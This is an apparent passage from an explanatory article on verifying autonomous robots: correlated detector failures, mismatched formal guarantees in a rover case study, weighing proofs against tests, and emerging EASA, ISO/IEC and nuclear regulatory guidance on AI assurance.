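A third detector would hardly help if steam also makes it miss. Reducing the shared misses from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the joint miss rate about ninefold, so it is better to choose detectors that fail for different reasons. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs would probably share many more misses than a camera and a laser scanner.

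Independence is also hard to demonstrate. If a tenth of misses are shared, the engineers should expect about two joint misses in 20,000 encounters, which would take this robot 400 days. But they would still have a 13 percent chance of seeing none, so the absence of joint misses over that period is weak evidence that the detectors fail independently.

The proof's value depends on how good perception is. Without the proof, the engineers might run 30,000 trials of the agent without a failure, which would support a wrong-decision rate below 1 in 10,000. With one detector, including that rate would raise the total by only a tenth, so the proof would make little difference. With two detectors that share a tenth of their misses, it would nearly double the total. If the detectors were independent, the agent's possible error rate would be a hundred times perception's, and the proof would matter a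 great deal. The proof also shows that more work on the agent's decisions won't reduce the risk from steam.

### Whether two techniques check the same property

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the June 2026 workshop report, calls it an open question how to combine the results of different techniques coherently. One difficulty it names is ensuring that the techniques verify the same property.

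The table-leg study had this problem. One requirement was that the robot hand over the leg if the person is ready. The robot met it in all 446 cases where it applied in the simulation, but in only 88 of 98 in the trials. The simulation's monitor counted the person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so it did not account for sensor errors. In the trials, people watched what the volunteers actually did, so the same requirement had a different meaning.

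Luckcuck and colleagues' rover has a less obvious example. In English, one of the agent's guarantees is that the rover returns to the exit if the radiation is dangerous or no points remain. The published formula amounts to this:

$$\text{for all } i:\ \ (\text{danger, or no point } i+1 \text{ exists}) \Rightarrow \text{go to the exit}$$

The formula doesn't connect $i$ to the rover's position. There are 12 points, so no point 13 exists, and the condition is always true for $i = 12$. Read literally, the formula requires the rover to go to the exit at every step, and no program could satisfy both this requirement and the guarantee that the rover inspects the points it reaches.

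The properties that AJPF checked sensibly require the rover to head for the exit eventually, not at every step, if it has reached point 12 or detected danger. The runtime monitor checks only the condition about radiation and omits the one about remaining points. The formula, the model checker and the monitor therefore use three different versions of one guarantee. A safety case that cites all three as evidence for the same claim would be wrong, although this doesn't mean the rover misbehaves. The researchers apply their rules for combining contracts by hand and hope to use an automatic theorem prover in future, which could also look for contradictions of this kind.

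### Weighing a proof against a test

The workshop report also raises the question of whether different techniques provide different levels of confidence, and whether anyone can calculate an overall figure. Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence as an open research challenge. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a proof usually covers a simplified model, whereas a test can run the real code, so they recommend using several methods on each component where possible.

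A rough calculation supports this advice. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the proof about the agent does not apply to the real robot, perhaps because someone left a possible input off the list. Suppose also that in that case the agent would fail in 1 encounter in 100. This doubt adds

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

to the estimated failure rate, as much as the two imperfect detectors do.

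Now the engineers run 300 trials on the real robot without a failure. An agent that failed once in 100 encounters would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time, so the chance that the proof doesn't apply falls to about 1 in 2,000. That doubt then adds only about 1 in 200,000 to the estimated failure rate per encounter. They would need about 600,000 trials without a failure to support a rate that low by testing alone.

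The weak point is the original 1 in 100, which is a judgement that no experiment can measure directly. Another engineer might say 1 in 10, or might expect failures to be too rare to show up in 300 trials. The calculation can help decide what to test next, but an assessor shouldn't treat its result as a measured failure rate.

### What assessors ask for

Regulators have begun to treat symbolic and sub-symbolic components separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first wrote AI guidance for machine learning, where it asks for "learning assurance" covering the training data and the training process as well as the finished model. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems whose human user is remote or absent.

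EASA calls the symbolic category logic- and knowledge-based AI, meaning systems in which a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from a store of knowledge. A conventional program of handwritten, traceable rules is outside the category, so the robot's stopping rule would probably count as ordinary software. A BDI agent is harder to classify, because people write every plan but the program selects which one to run.

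None of this is binding yet. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the new guidance as a proposed issue. EASA has also proposed formal rules on trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

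The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 instead sorts AI technology by whether existing methods can assure it. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440.

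These classes are more useful to a designer than a simple split between symbolic and learned components. A small learned decision tree could be in Class I alongside the stopping rule, and a small network with a clear numerical property might be in Class II. The network that recognises people could be in Class II if the assessor accepts statistical evidence and a separate laser scanner, and in Class III if not.

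For nuclear sites, the main joint guidance is a set of principles that the UK, US and Canadian regulators issued in 2024. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who assessed their own inspection-robot example against the principles, emphasise modularity, risk management, secure design and continuous oversight. The principles do not specify how much evidence a developer needs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists model checking, runtime verification and simulation as techniques for its nuclear inspection robot, but it describes acceptable assurance for autonomy on nuclear sites as an open problem.
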